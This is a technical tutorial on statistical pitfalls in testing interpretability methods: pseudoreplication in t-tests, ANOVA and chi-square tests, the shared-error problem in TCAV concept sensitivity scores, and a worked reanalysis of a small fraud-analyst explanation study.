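# Statistical pitfalls when testing whether an interpretability method helps: t-tests, ANOVA and chi-square on explanation scores

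## Explanation scores and what the three tests assume

Interpretability methods aim to explain how a machine-learning model arrives at its outputs. An explanation may be a heat map over the words of a text, a sentence about what activates one neuron, or a list of the factors behind a credit decision. Researchers measure the quality of explanations with a number, called an explanation score, and check whether it differs between conditions, such as two explanation methods, two variants of a model, or the same screen with and without explanations. They often use one of three classical tests. A t-test compares two averages, an analysis of variance (ANOVA) compares several, and a chi-square test compares counts.

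All three tests assume that observations are independent. Explanation scores often violate this assumption, because a thousand scores may come from only five training runs or twenty raters. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers, published between 1981 and 2024, on how to evaluate language technology and machine learning. Recurring complaints in those papers include violated independence, uncorrected multiple comparisons and samples too small to detect much.

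### What "the method helps" can mean

The most modest version of the claim is that the new method's explanations score higher, while the model under study stays the same. For example, *SAEExplainer* (2026) presents a system that describes the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in words. SAEs are networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many. The system's descriptions scored 58.4 on one of the paper's metrics, compared with 33.9 for descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public platform for SAE features.

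A bolder claim is that the model itself has become easier to interpret. Testing this means keeping the explanation procedure fixed and changing the model. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a mean score of 0.866 over 100 neurons of a language model with sparsity built in, compared with 0.605 for a dense model that predicts text equally well. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) makes a similar claim about single weights. Roughly 15% and 10% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models passed its test of interpretability, compared with about 1% in a dense one.

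The claim that matters most to users is that people do better with the explanations than without them. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the behavioural value of an explanation as the average difference in people's accuracy with and without it. Its reanalysis of two earlier experiments found a reliable gain when people tried to spot deceptive texts, but little gain when they judged the sentiment of a text, because the explanations added almost nothing to what people could already see.

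Evidence for one claim is weak evidence for the others. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs and compared how well language models could describe their features with how well the features worked for steering (changing a model's behaviour by amplifying a feature). The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a rank correlation of about 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the association vanished among the features that steered best. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), a user study on reporting illegal online content, also found that one type of AI support improved people's decisions without reliably improving coders' ratings of the explanations that went with those decisions.

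Many papers never state which claim they are making. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, complain that new explanation methods typically come with derivations and experiments but no account of which human question they help to answer. A statistical test cannot fix this, because a t-test on description scores only supports claims about those scores, even when the abstract draws conclusions about users.

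### The main kinds of score

Human ratings are grades that people give to explanations, usually on a short scale such as 1 to 5. Decision accuracy is the share of tasks that people get right while they can see the explanations.

An autointerpretability score replaces the human with language models. One model describes a feature and another tests the description. In the version that Wang and colleagues used, a judge model predicts which unseen texts activate the feature, and the score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing scores about 0.5 on a balanced set of texts. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes another version, in which GPT-4 sees five text fragments that strongly activate the feature and proposes an explanation. GPT-3.5 then uses the explanation to simulate the activations on ten further fragments, and the score is the correlation between simulated and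 real activations. A worthless description scores about 0 in this version, and a gain of 0.1 does not mean the same thing on the two scales.

Concept sensitivity measures how a model's output changes when its internal activations move in the direction of a human concept, such as "striped". Researchers commonly compare this with the model's sensitivity to randomly chosen concepts. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of explanation metrics, lists significance tests against such random baselines as standard practice.

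### The three tests

Suppose two conditions have n₁ and n₂ scores, with means x̄₁ and x̄₂ and sample variances s₁² and s₂². The two-sample t-test divides the difference in means by its standard error:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

The t-test's null hypothesis is that the two population means are equal. The test assumes that all scores are independent, both within and across conditions, and that the sample means are roughly normally distributed. An older form pools the two sample variances, which adds the assumption that the population variances are equal. It has n₁ + n₂ − 2 degrees of freedom (the number of independent pieces of information left for estimating the noise).

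When both conditions provide a score for the same item, say two descriptions of one feature, the paired t-test works on the n differences, with mean d̄ and standard deviation s_d:

t = d̄ / (s_d / √n), with n − 1 degrees of freedom

A paired t-test allows the two scores in a pair to depend on each other to any degree, but it assumes that the differences are independent across pairs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing whenever two language models answer the same questions, because the variance of the difference shrinks by twice the covariance of their scores. If both conditions have the same variance and their scores correlate at 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated gain without requiring more data.

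For k conditions and N scores in total, with nⱼ scores in condition j and overall mean x̄, one-way ANOVA compares the spread between conditions with the spread inside them:

F = [Σⱼ nⱼ(x̄ⱼ − x̄)² / (k − 1)] / [Σⱼ Σᵢ (xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ)² / (N − k)]

ANOVA's null hypothesis is that all k condition means are equal. The test makes the same assumptions as the pooled t-test, and with two conditions F is the square of the pooled t. A large F does not show which means differ, so researchers usually run further tests, and they then need to correct for how many they run.

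The chi-square test applies to a table of counts, such as right and wrong decisions with and without explanations. For each cell it compares the observed count O with the count E that would arise if rows and columns were unrelated, which is the row total times the column total, divided by the grand total:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E, with (rows − 1)(columns − 1) degrees of freedom

The chi-square test assumes that each count comes from a separate, independent observation and that the expected counts are not tiny (a common rule of thumb is at least five). If people get 80 of 100 decisions right with explanations and 70 of 100 without, χ² is 2.67 and p is about 0.10. Entering every decision twice leaves the percentages unchanged but doubles χ² to 5.33 and lowers p to 0.02. Recording several closely related decisions by one person as separate observations is close to entering duplicates.

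### P-values, intervals and power

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress the role of those other assumptions in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. A small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis and the other assumptions taken together, but it does not show which of them is false. With a thousand scores from five runs, p = 0.0005 may mean that the methods differ, or only that the scores were not independent. A p-value is also not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found this misreading even among people with advanced statistical training.

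A 95% confidence interval is the range of effect sizes that a test at the 5% level would not reject. Its coverage is the share of intervals from repeated studies that actually contain the true effect, which is 95% if the assumptions hold. Power is the probability that a test gives a significant result when a difference of a given size exists. A non-significant result from a study with low power is poor evidence that a method makes no difference.

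### The unit of analysis

The unit of analysis is what a test counts as one independent observation. Choosing the wrong unit leads to pseudoreplication, the error of counting related measurements as if they were independent. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) gives an example in which ten rats, five of them treated, each perform a task on three days. A t-test on all 30 measurements has 28 degrees of freedom, and t = 2.1 gives p = 0.045. With the rat as the unit, there are only 8 degrees of freedom, and the same t gives p = 0.069.

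That correction leaves t unchanged. A larger problem is that related measurements also make the standard error too small, which inflates t. Lazic cites a calculation for two conditions with ten measurements each, where measurements in the same condition have an intraclass correlation (ICC, the share of total variance that lies between groups) of 0.30. With no true difference, the t-test is significant 37% of the time instead of 5%.

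In interpretability terms, this is a comparison of two training runs, one per condition, with ten features scored in each. A run is one execution of training or of the scoring procedure, with its own random choices, set by a seed. Those choices affect all the features from that run. With only one run per condition, no formula can separate the effect of the method from the effect of those choices, however many features the researchers score.

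Biologists often get this wrong when they treat parent animals and measure the offspring. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, surveyed studies with this design and found that only 22% replicated the right unit and 46% had pseudoreplication. The rest gave too little information to tell. The design is similar when a researcher changes how a model trains and then scores its neurons, because the treatment is applied to the model but the measurements are taken on the neurons.

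The right unit depends on the claim. *SAEExplainer* tests its gains with features as the unit, which fits the claim that this trained system would also describe other features better. It reports the variation over four training seeds separately. *RewardExplainer* (2026), which explains the models that score a chatbot's answers, runs paired tests on the same 300 pairs of answers for each of three training seeds and finds significant gains with all three. This is decent evidence that the result does not depend on one lucky seed, but for a claim about the training method, the number of independent trainings is three, not 900. *ICON decomposition* (2026), which audits the concepts that neural networks rely on, runs five analyses that reuse the same participants. It takes the cautious approach of not pooling their p-values, and counts an effect as significant only if the largest of the five is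 below a corrected threshold.

### How much related scores are worth

How much information does a related score add? Take one group of m scores, each with variance σ², in which any two scores have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the group's mean:

Var(x̄) = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the scores were independent, the variance of their mean would be σ²/m. The factor in brackets is the design effect. Averaging over several independent groups of the same size divides both variances by the number of groups and leaves the factor unchanged. The correlation ρ is the ICC. Two scores from one group share only the group's deviation, so their covariance equals the variance between groups, and dividing it by the total variance gives ρ. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized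 trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) presents the formula as the standard tool for planning trials that assign whole clinics or schools to a treatment.

Suppose each condition has 5 runs, with 200 features scored in each run, and ρ is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95, so the 1,000 scores in each condition carry as much information as about 91 independent scores. The standard error grows by a factor of √10.95, or about 3.3. A naive t of 3.5, with p about 0.0005, falls to about 1.1. With ten runs there are 8 degrees of freedom, so p rises to about 0.3.

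Grouping also reduces power. A thousand independent scores per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 0.13 standard deviations (Cohen's d). With this grouping, the gain has to be at least 0.41 for the same chance. Scoring more features barely helps, because five runs with ρ = 0.05 can never provide more information than 5/0.05 = 100 independent scores. Using more runs helps more, since the same 1,000 scores spread over 50 runs of 20 features would be worth about 513 independent scores.

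A value of 0.05 is realistic: *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most ICCs in practice between 0.00 and 0.20, though they vary widely. Values for language models can be much higher. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found a ρ of about 0.74 among maths problems made from the same template and 0.034 among coding tasks from the same software repository. When 100 maths problems came from only 10 templates, naive 95% intervals contained the true score 51% of the time. Miller found that standard errors that allow for grouping were three times the naive ones on a reading test with several questions per passage. These values come from benchmark scores and do not carry over directly to explanation scores, but they show that ρ depends heavily on what the groups are and that even a small ρ matters when groups are large.

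### When the formula does not apply

The formula applies when each group belongs to a single condition. Often, though, every group includes every condition: each rater grades both methods, or both methods describe features from the same run. A generous rater then raises both averages, and the effect cancels out of the difference. *Sample Size Calculations for Partially Clustered Trials* gives a design effect that covers both layouts. It equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ when each group has one condition and 1 − ρ when every group splits evenly between two. In the second layout, the naive test is slightly too cautious, and applying the usual formula would discount most of the evidence.

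However, the effect must be the same in every group. If some raters prefer the new method and others the old one, their preferences do not cancel. Rutterford and colleagues give a formula that shows how quickly such differences raise the design effect in cross-over trials, where each group goes through both conditions. For groups with m scores in total, half under each condition, the design effect is 1 + (m/2 − 1)ρ − (m/2)η, where η is the correlation between scores from the same group under different conditions. With m = 200 and ρ = η = 0.05, the design effect is 0.95. If η drops to 0.04, it more than doubles, to 1.95.

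Aarts, Dolan and colleagues (2015), in *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect*, simulated both situations. When only the average level varied between groups, ignoring the groups reduced power by up to about 25% for a small effect in a small sample. When the effect itself varied between groups, ignoring that variation could raise the false positive rate to between 20% and 50%.

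A simple remedy is to compute one difference per group and run a paired t-test on those differences. Aarts and colleagues prefer a mixed-effects model because, they argue, averaging loses information. *Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data in neuroscience* disputes this for balanced data, and in its worked example both approaches give t = 2.51 and p = 0.029. The paired t-test seems good enough when groups are of equal size.

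Other departures are common but matter less. When group sizes differ a lot, using the average size in the formula understates the design effect. With few groups, the degrees of freedom must be based on the number of groups, as in the example above. The formula also assumes an unlimited number of groups. Qiu drew templates from a limited pool, and the textbook formula underpredicted the growth in the standard deviation by 13 to 21% until the calculation accounted for the limited pool.

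### Why skewed scores usually do less harm

Researchers tend to worry more about normality than about independence. Explanation scores are rarely normal, because ratings take only a few values and accuracies cluster near the maximum. But a t-test needs the mean to be normally distributed, not the individual scores, and the mean of many independent scores is approximately normal for almost any distribution of scores. Collecting more scores therefore fixes most problems with non-normality. It doesn't fix dependence if the extra scores come from the same groups, because the design effect grows with m, the number of scores per group.

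Knief and Forstmeier (2021), in *Violating the normality assumption may be the lesser of two evils*, simulated 100 combinations of mostly non-normal distributions, some extremely skewed, with no true effect in any. At a nominal 5% level, the false positive rate stayed between 4.4% and 5.2% with 1,000 observations and between 3.7% and 5.8% with 100. They judge that independence is probably the riskiest assumption to violate, and the 37% in Lazic's example supports this.

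The exceptions involve small samples and extreme values. With 10 observations, the most skewed combinations in Knief and Forstmeier's simulations gave false positives 8.6 to 11% of the time. Very small p-values remain unreliable at larger sample sizes. With 100 observations and the most skewed distribution, a p-value near 10⁻¹⁰ occurred about once in a thousand tests. Unequal variances can also produce many false positives when the smaller sample is the more variable one. They cite a case with 15 and 5 observations and a tenfold difference in variance, where a t-test that assumes equal variances gave 23% false positives.

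Right-or-wrong scores need care even at sample sizes that many researchers running user studies would consider comfortable. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that normal-theory 95% intervals for a single accuracy contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. If every answer is right, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty. They recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a formula for proportions that standard software includes.

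## Concept sensitivity scores: a t-test on hundreds of repeated runs

Concept sensitivity scores are prone to pseudoreplication because a computer can easily produce hundreds of them. The best-known method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), includes a t-test, which in the original version typically uses 500 scores. All 500 depend on the same example images of the concept, often only a few dozen, so a chance property of those images can produce a tiny p-value.

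### From example images to a score

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV to test whether a concept that people understand, such as stripes, affects a trained network's predictions, such as "zebra". The procedure has five steps:

1. The researcher collects images that show the concept, and a set of random images.
2. The network processes both sets, and the researcher records the activations at one layer. Each image is now a vector of numbers.
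3. A linear classifier learns to separate the concept vectors from the random ones. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the concept side, is the concept activation vector (CAV).
4. For each image x of the class under study, the researcher computes a directional derivative, which is the rate at which the network's output for that class changes as the activations move along the CAV. In symbols, S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v, where f(x) is the activations, h is the rest of the network up to the class output, and v is the CAV scaled to length 1.
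5. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive.

If the derivative is positive for 90 of 100 zebra images, the score is 0.9. A score near 1 means the concept pushes almost every image towards the class, a score near 0 means it pushes almost every image away, and 0.5 means it has no consistent effect. Only the sign of each derivative counts, so a tiny positive value adds as much to the score as a large one.

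Researchers use these scores to look for bias as well as for sensible behaviour. Kim and colleagues found that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras, but also that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". A false positive would lead researchers to report a bias that the network does not have.

### The significance test

Any two sets of images will produce a CAV, even if both are random. To screen out meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues repeat steps 2 to 5, typically 500 times, with a new set of random images each time. They then run a two-sided t-test of the null hypothesis that the mean score is 0.5. The calculation is the same as in a paired t-test, with each run's score minus 0.5 in place of the difference within a pair.

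They also apply a Bonferroni correction (a stricter threshold when there are several tests) for two hypotheses. They reason that a meaningful concept should give consistent scores across runs. As evidence that the test works, they report that it removed CAVs for "dotted" that had produced high scores for zebras at one layer. This shows that the test rejects some CAVs, but not how often it accepts a meaningless one.

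A later version of the test compares two samples. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) use 30 runs and also compute scores for random CAVs, which come from classifiers that separate two random sets of images. They compare the two mean scores with Welch's t-test, which does not assume equal variances, and require p < 0.01. The advantage is that the baseline no longer has to be 0.5, although they find it is often very close. Importantly, every run uses the same concept images, and only the random images change.

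### What the runs have in common

The score of run r is the sum of three parts:

T_r = μ + b + e_r

Here μ is the mean score over all the sets of concept images that the researcher might have collected. The shared error b is the deviation caused by the set actually collected, and it is identical in every run. The run error e_r comes from that run's random images. If the two errors have standard deviations σ_b and σ_e, the variance of the mean score T̄ over R runs is

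Var(T̄) = σ_b² + σ_e²/R

The t-test estimates its standard error from the spread between runs. Since b is the same in every run, it adds nothing to that spread. The squared standard error therefore estimates only σ_e²/R and omits σ_b², which can't be estimated from these runs however many there are.

Suppose a concept has no effect, so that μ = 0.5, and use the invented values σ_b = 0.05, σ_e = 0.10 and R = 500. The t-test's standard error is about 0.0045, but the true standard deviation of the mean is about 0.050, which is 11 times as large. The test is therefore significant at the 5% level about 86% of the time. This false positive rate rises with the number of runs, from about 26% with 10 runs to 49% with 30 and 96% with 5,000. The intraclass correlation between runs is 0.2, so 500 runs give as much information about μ as five independent scores.

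The t-test does correctly test a narrower claim, that the mean score for these particular concept images would still differ from 0.5 if someone drew new random images. All 500 runs use the same concept images, so their agreement can look like replication without showing that the result holds for other images of the concept. A claim about stripes in general needs evidence from more than one set of striped images.

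Comparing with random CAVs does not solve the problem either, because the concept scores still share b. If both samples had 30 scores, with the same invented values, and the random scores were independent of each other, Welch's test at the 1% level would give false positives about 20% of the time. The random scores may not be independent, because ten random sets form 45 pairs and each set appears in nine of them.

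Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, measured how much scores vary between runs when only the random images change. Their fitted curves imply that, with 50 random images per run, σ_e is about 0.05 at two layers of an image classifier, and about 0.11 and 0.17 at two layers of a text classifier. The invented value of 0.10 is therefore a reasonable middle value.

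The size of σ_b is harder to pin down, but theory gives some guidance. The simplest kind of CAV is the mean activation of the concept images minus the mean activation of the random images. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, give its covariance as

Cov(v) = Σ_r/n_r + Σ_c/n_c

where Σ_r and Σ_c are the covariances of the random and the concept activations, and n_r and n_c are the numbers of images. Averaging over runs shrinks only the first term. With equally large sets, the shared part would be a quarter of the run-to-run part, as in the example, if concept images had a quarter of the variance of random ones. This is a result about directions and not about scores, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that σ_b = 0.05 is not an extreme choice.

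One remedy is to collect several independent sets of concept images, average the runs within each set, and do the t-test on the averages. Ten sets with 50 runs each still make 500 runs, but the test has 9 degrees of freedom instead of 499, and its false positive rate returns to about 5%. Under the invented values, it would still have an 80% chance of detecting a true mean score of 0.55. The drawback is the work of finding ten sets of images.

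### Negative controls and a permutation test

In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) checked the t-test on negative controls, pairs of a concept and a class that should be unrelated. They paired colours with the class "apron" and textures with the class "great white shark", and tested five layers of GoogLeNet, an image classifier that Kim and colleagues had also studied. The t-test on TCAV scores was significant every time for both pairs, even after a Bonferroni correction.

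They proposed a permutation test instead. Their classifier separates images of one concept from images of related ones, such as stripes from dots and zigzags. The test repeats the following procedure 500 times: shuffle the concept labels among these images, train a new CAV on the shuffled labels and recompute the score. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose score is at least as far from neutral as the score from the original labels.

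This addresses the shared error because every shuffle creates a new pretend concept with its own chance deviation. The null distribution therefore includes the variation that the t-test misses, and its spread is not divided by √R. Pfau and colleagues say the t-test fails because the shuffled CAVs are not normally distributed and because the test underestimates the variance of the null distribution. The second reason is probably more important, since with 500 runs non-normality alone would do little harm.

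They also replaced the derivative in the score, which describes an infinitely small move, with a step of fixed length along the CAV. They then check whether this step raises the predicted probability of the class. With this score and the permutation test, false positives fell to 5% for colours and 13% for textures, and to 0% for both after the Bonferroni correction.

To separate the two changes, they applied three tests to each score on the shark textures, without correcting for multiple tests. The middle row uses random directions for the null distribution instead of directions from shuffled labels.

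| Test | False positives, score of Pfau and colleagues | False positives, TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation of concept labels | 13% | 60% |
| Random directions | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

Replacing only the TCAV score lowers the rate from 100% to 93%, while replacing only the t-test lowers it to 60%. The rate gets near 5% only when both are replaced.

Pfau and colleagues explain how a meaningless direction could give such extreme scores. If the rest of the network were linear, moving along a given direction would have the same effect on every image. Any direction, even a random one, would then score exactly 0 or 1. They find that scores become more extreme in layers closer to the output, where the rest of the network is closer to linear. A score that is 0 or 1 with equal chance has a standard deviation of 0.5, ten times the invented σ_b above. Even a σ_b of 0.2 would raise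 the false positive rate in the example to about 96%, so 100% on the controls is not surprising.

Still, these results come from few tests. The percentages are consistent with 15 texture tests (three textures at five layers) and 20 colour tests (four colours at five layers), which would mean that 13% is 2 out of 15. Even if those 15 tests were independent, a 95% Wilson interval for the false positive rate would run from about 4% to 38%, and they are not independent because they all use one network. The evidence against the t-test is convincing, since a valid test at the 5% level would hardly ever be significant every time, but these are too few cases to show whether the permutation test has the right error rate.

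The controls also rely on intuition. Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the network ignores texture when it recognises sharks. If it uses texture a little, some of the "false" positives are true. They considered using an untrained network instead, since the right answer is then known, but CAVs often separate concepts less accurately in untrained networks, and the result might not apply to trained ones.

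The 60% for the TCAV score may have another cause. Shuffling labels destroys the concept, so the null hypothesis is that the labels carry no information about the activations. Rejecting it doesn't show that the network uses the concept to predict the class. A network can represent stripes clearly without using them to recognise sharks, and the stripe direction may still behave differently from a noise direction. The score itself may also be at fault. On tissue images with artificially raised contrast, Pfau and colleagues compared predicted sensitivity with the actual effect of changing the contrast slightly. The rank correlation was 0.85 for their score and −0.09 for TCAV's derivative. However, Kim and colleagues designed TCAV to describe whole classes, so single images are a harsh test of it.

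A smaller flaw is that the p-value formula returns exactly zero if no shuffled score is as extreme as the real one. A p-value of zero remains significant after any correction for multiple tests, but 500 shuffles cannot justify it. The usual fix is to count the real labelling as one of the shuffles.

### When the network is the shared part

New concept images in every run would remove one shared error, but all the runs would still use the same trained network. In *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter. They trained a network to detect atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, from ten-second stretches of heart recordings. On new patients, its area under the ROC curve was 0.976, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

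They tested three concepts (irregular timing of heartbeats, abnormal beats, and closeness in time to a change of rhythm) at three depths of the network. Each test used 200 runs, and each run drew a fresh sample of up to 300 stretches that showed the concept and 300 that did not. To prevent a concept from merely standing in for the diagnosis, they repeated the analysis with CAVs built only from stretches without atrial fibrillation. Eight of the nine associations were significant in this stricter analysis.

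Then they trained four more networks, changing only the random seed. Across the five networks, 39 of the 45 tests were significant. But for four of the nine combinations of concept and depth, the significant results pointed in opposite directions. Abnormal beats at the middle depth, for example, counted significantly against a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in two networks and significantly in favour of it in the other three.

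Jennah and colleagues classify three of the nine associations as replicated and two as inconclusive. One of the three was not significant in the original network, so by their own criterion it should not count as replicated. But the evidence comes from one architecture and one dataset, and five trainings are too few to estimate how often reversals happen in general.

Their main test was also a permutation test, with 10,000 shuffles. Unlike the test Pfau and colleagues used, it shuffles the finished run scores between the concept group and the random group and never retrains a CAV on shuffled labels. It doesn't assume normality, but it still treats the 200 runs as independent observations, which is also the t-test's main weakness. Jennah and colleagues state that the 200 runs are not independent trainings, so the sample size for a claim about the architecture is five.

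### Neutral concepts stay noisy

A natural response to noisy scores is to use more images. Wenkmann and Garreau show that the variance of the CAV itself falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images, and so does the variance of each directional derivative. They prove this for several kinds of CAV and confirm it on images, tables, text and combinations of images and text.

In most of their settings, the variance of the TCAV score eventually stopped falling, even though the CAV kept getting more precise. According to their fitted curves, the score's standard deviation would never drop below about 0.04 at one layer of the image classifier or 0.15 at one layer of the text classifier, however many random examples they used.

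The cause is the rule that counts only signs. Schnoor and colleagues model the estimated derivative for one image as normally distributed, with true value m and variance σ²/N. The probability that the estimate is positive is then

P(S > 0) = Φ(√N · m/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If m is above zero, this probability approaches 1 as N grows, and the image's contribution to the score settles down. If m is exactly zero, the probability is 1/2 for every N. The estimate gets closer and closer to zero, but its sign remains a coin flip, with a variance of 1/4. Using more images of the class does not average this out, because all of them depend on the same CAV and many can flip together.

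The concept images are also random in the model, so the same argument applies to b. For a neutral concept, σ_b need not shrink when the researcher collects more concept images, which is unfortunate because the significance test is meant to screen out neutral concepts. Consistent with this, larger concept sets in Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments made the CAVs and derivatives more stable, but their effect on the scores was less predictable.

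Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting the random images over several runs and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. This is sound advice for getting a reproducible score, but their analysis holds the concept images fixed, so averaging reduces only the σ_e²/R term and leaves σ_b² unchanged.

### What α-TCAV changes

Schnoor and colleagues instead propose α-TCAV, a score that replaces the all-or-nothing count with a smooth curve. Each image contributes Φ(αS), which is close to 0 when the derivative S is large and negative, close to 1 when it is large and positive, and close to 1/2 when it is near zero. The parameter α sets how steep the curve is, and the original TCAV score is the limit as α goes to infinity.

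They derive two settings:

- α† = √N/σ. An image's contribution is then the probability that its true derivative is positive, given the estimate and no prior information.
- α* = √(N/(s − 1))/σ. The expected score then equals that of averaging s separate runs, but it takes only one CAV and the variance is no larger.

The noise level σ/√N varies across the images in a class, so they estimate it separately for each image from the covariance of the CAV.

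The gains for a neutral concept are limited. With α†, an image's contribution is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12 instead of 1/4. With α* and s = 5, the variance is about 0.032, compared with 0.05 for the average of five runs. None of these variances shrinks as N grows, because both settings make the curve steeper at the same rate as the estimate improves. A fixed α would let a neutral concept's score settle at 0.5, but its contributions would no longer have the interpretation that α† gives them.

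Schnoor and colleagues disagree with Wenkmann and Garreau about splitting the images over several runs. They recommend putting all the images into one CAV, because smaller runs pull the expected score towards 0.5. Suppose an image's true derivative is twice the standard error of the estimate from the full set. One run on the full set then gets the sign right 98% of the time, but each of five smaller runs does so only 81% of the time. Splitting also raises the variance in this case, from 0.022 to 0.030. It helps when the concept is close to neutral, where five runs reduce the variance from 0.25 to 0.05. The better choice therefore depends on the strength of the effect, which the researcher does not know in advance.

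In experiments with ten attributes and ten species of birds, the original TCAV score was consistently the most variable and the score with α* the least variable. The rankings of concepts hardly changed, so the practical benefit is mostly a more accurate picture of the uncertainty. The experiments also exposed a problem that smoothing cannot fix. Some attributes are more common in certain species, so a CAV for such an attribute partly captures the species. When Schnoor and colleagues balanced the species, the share of images with a positive derivative sometimes changed considerably. A permutation test would not catch this problem either, since a direction that captures the wrong concept can still differ reliably from noise.

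α-TCAV does include the variation between concept images in its estimate of the noise, which the original t-test leaves out. But it is a score and not a new significance test for a class. Running a t-test over the contributions of the class's images would bring pseudoreplication back, because every one of those contributions depends on the same CAV.

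## Fraud analysts with and without explanations: a chi-square test on three people's decisions

Experts' decisions are much harder to collect than runs of a computer program, so studies with professionals often rely on a few people who each make many decisions. If a chi-square test counts every decision as a separate observation, a small p-value gives little evidence about anyone outside the study. Two studies of fraud detection, both with the same three analysts, illustrate this and several related problems.

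### Three stages of information

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help analysts who review payments to an online retailer. A machine-learning model gives each payment a risk score, and the analysts accept or decline the payments that the model is unsure about. The experiment had three stages, always in the same order. In the first stage, the analysts saw only the data about each payment. In the second they also saw the model's score, and in the third they also saw an explanation listing the six features that contributed most to the score. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, three methods that divide a model's output among its input features.

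Each of the first two stages had 200 payments, and each explanation method had 300. About half of the payments were fraudulent, and no payment appeared in more than one condition. Jesus and colleagues chose a significance level of 10% instead of the usual 5%.

| Condition | Accuracy | Correct decisions (inferred) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 124 of 200 | 59.5 s |
| Score | 51.0% | 100 of 196 | 44.6 s |
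| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 174 of 297 | 50.3 s |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 169 of 299 | 43.0 s |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 178 of 298 | 45.7 s |

The counts are the ones that fit the published percentages. They suggest that a few decisions are missing from most conditions.

### The chi-square test

The largest difference in accuracy is between data only and the score. Across these two conditions, 224 of 396 decisions were correct. If the score made no difference, the expected number of correct decisions with data only would be 200 × 224/396 = 113.1, but the analysts got 124 right. All four cells of the table are off by the same 10.87, so

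χ² = 10.87² × (1/113.1 + 1/86.9 + 1/110.9 + 1/85.1) ≈ 4.86

With one degree of freedom, p is about 0.028. Jesus and colleagues report p = 0.08, which is significant only because they use a 10% level. They don't show the calculation, but the difference probably comes from the Holm correction, which they say they use and which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. They compared these conditions on three measures (accuracy, the share of frauds caught and the share of legitimate payments declined), and three times 0.028 is about 0.08.

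The test also ignores a difference between the two samples. The published rates imply that the data-only stage had 92 frauds among 200 payments (46%), while the score stage had 104 among 196 (53%). The analysts accepted at least three quarters of payments in both stages, so they were bound to look less accurate when more of the payments were fraudulent. With an equal mix of frauds and legitimate payments, their accuracy would have been 60.1% with data only and 52.7% with the score. The gap shrinks from 11 points to about 7, and p rises to about 0.08 before any correction. (This happens to match the reported value, but Jesus and colleagues describe no such adjustment.)

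A single chi-square test of all five conditions gives χ² = 5.87 with 4 degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.21). This is weak evidence that accuracy differed between the conditions, even if every decision is treated as independent.

### Significant in one comparison but not in another

According to the abstract, all three explanation methods improved accuracy over the score alone, but the results section reports that this improvement was not statistically significant. From the counts above, SHAP's gain is 8.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 17.7 and p of about 0.06 before correction. The data fit a large gain about as well as almost no gain. The study could also easily have missed a modest gain, because Jesus and colleagues planned the sample size around a difference of 15 points. A true gain of 5 points would have had only about a 29% chance of reaching significance at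 the 10% level, even without a correction.

A significant result and a non-significant one can come from very similar effects. Accuracy was significantly lower with the score than with data only, but not significantly lower with the score and an explanation. Comparing these p-values makes it easy to reach the abstract's conclusion, because the explanations seem to have restored the lost accuracy. Gelman (2005) warns against this mistake in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*. In Gelman's example, one experiment estimates an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, both with a standard error of 10. Only the first is significant, but the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, which is well within the range of chance.

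In the fraud study, both comparisons use the same data-only decisions, which cancel out:

(SHAP − data only) − (score − data only) = SHAP − score

The right test of whether SHAP repaired the damage is therefore the direct comparison between SHAP and the score, which was not significant.

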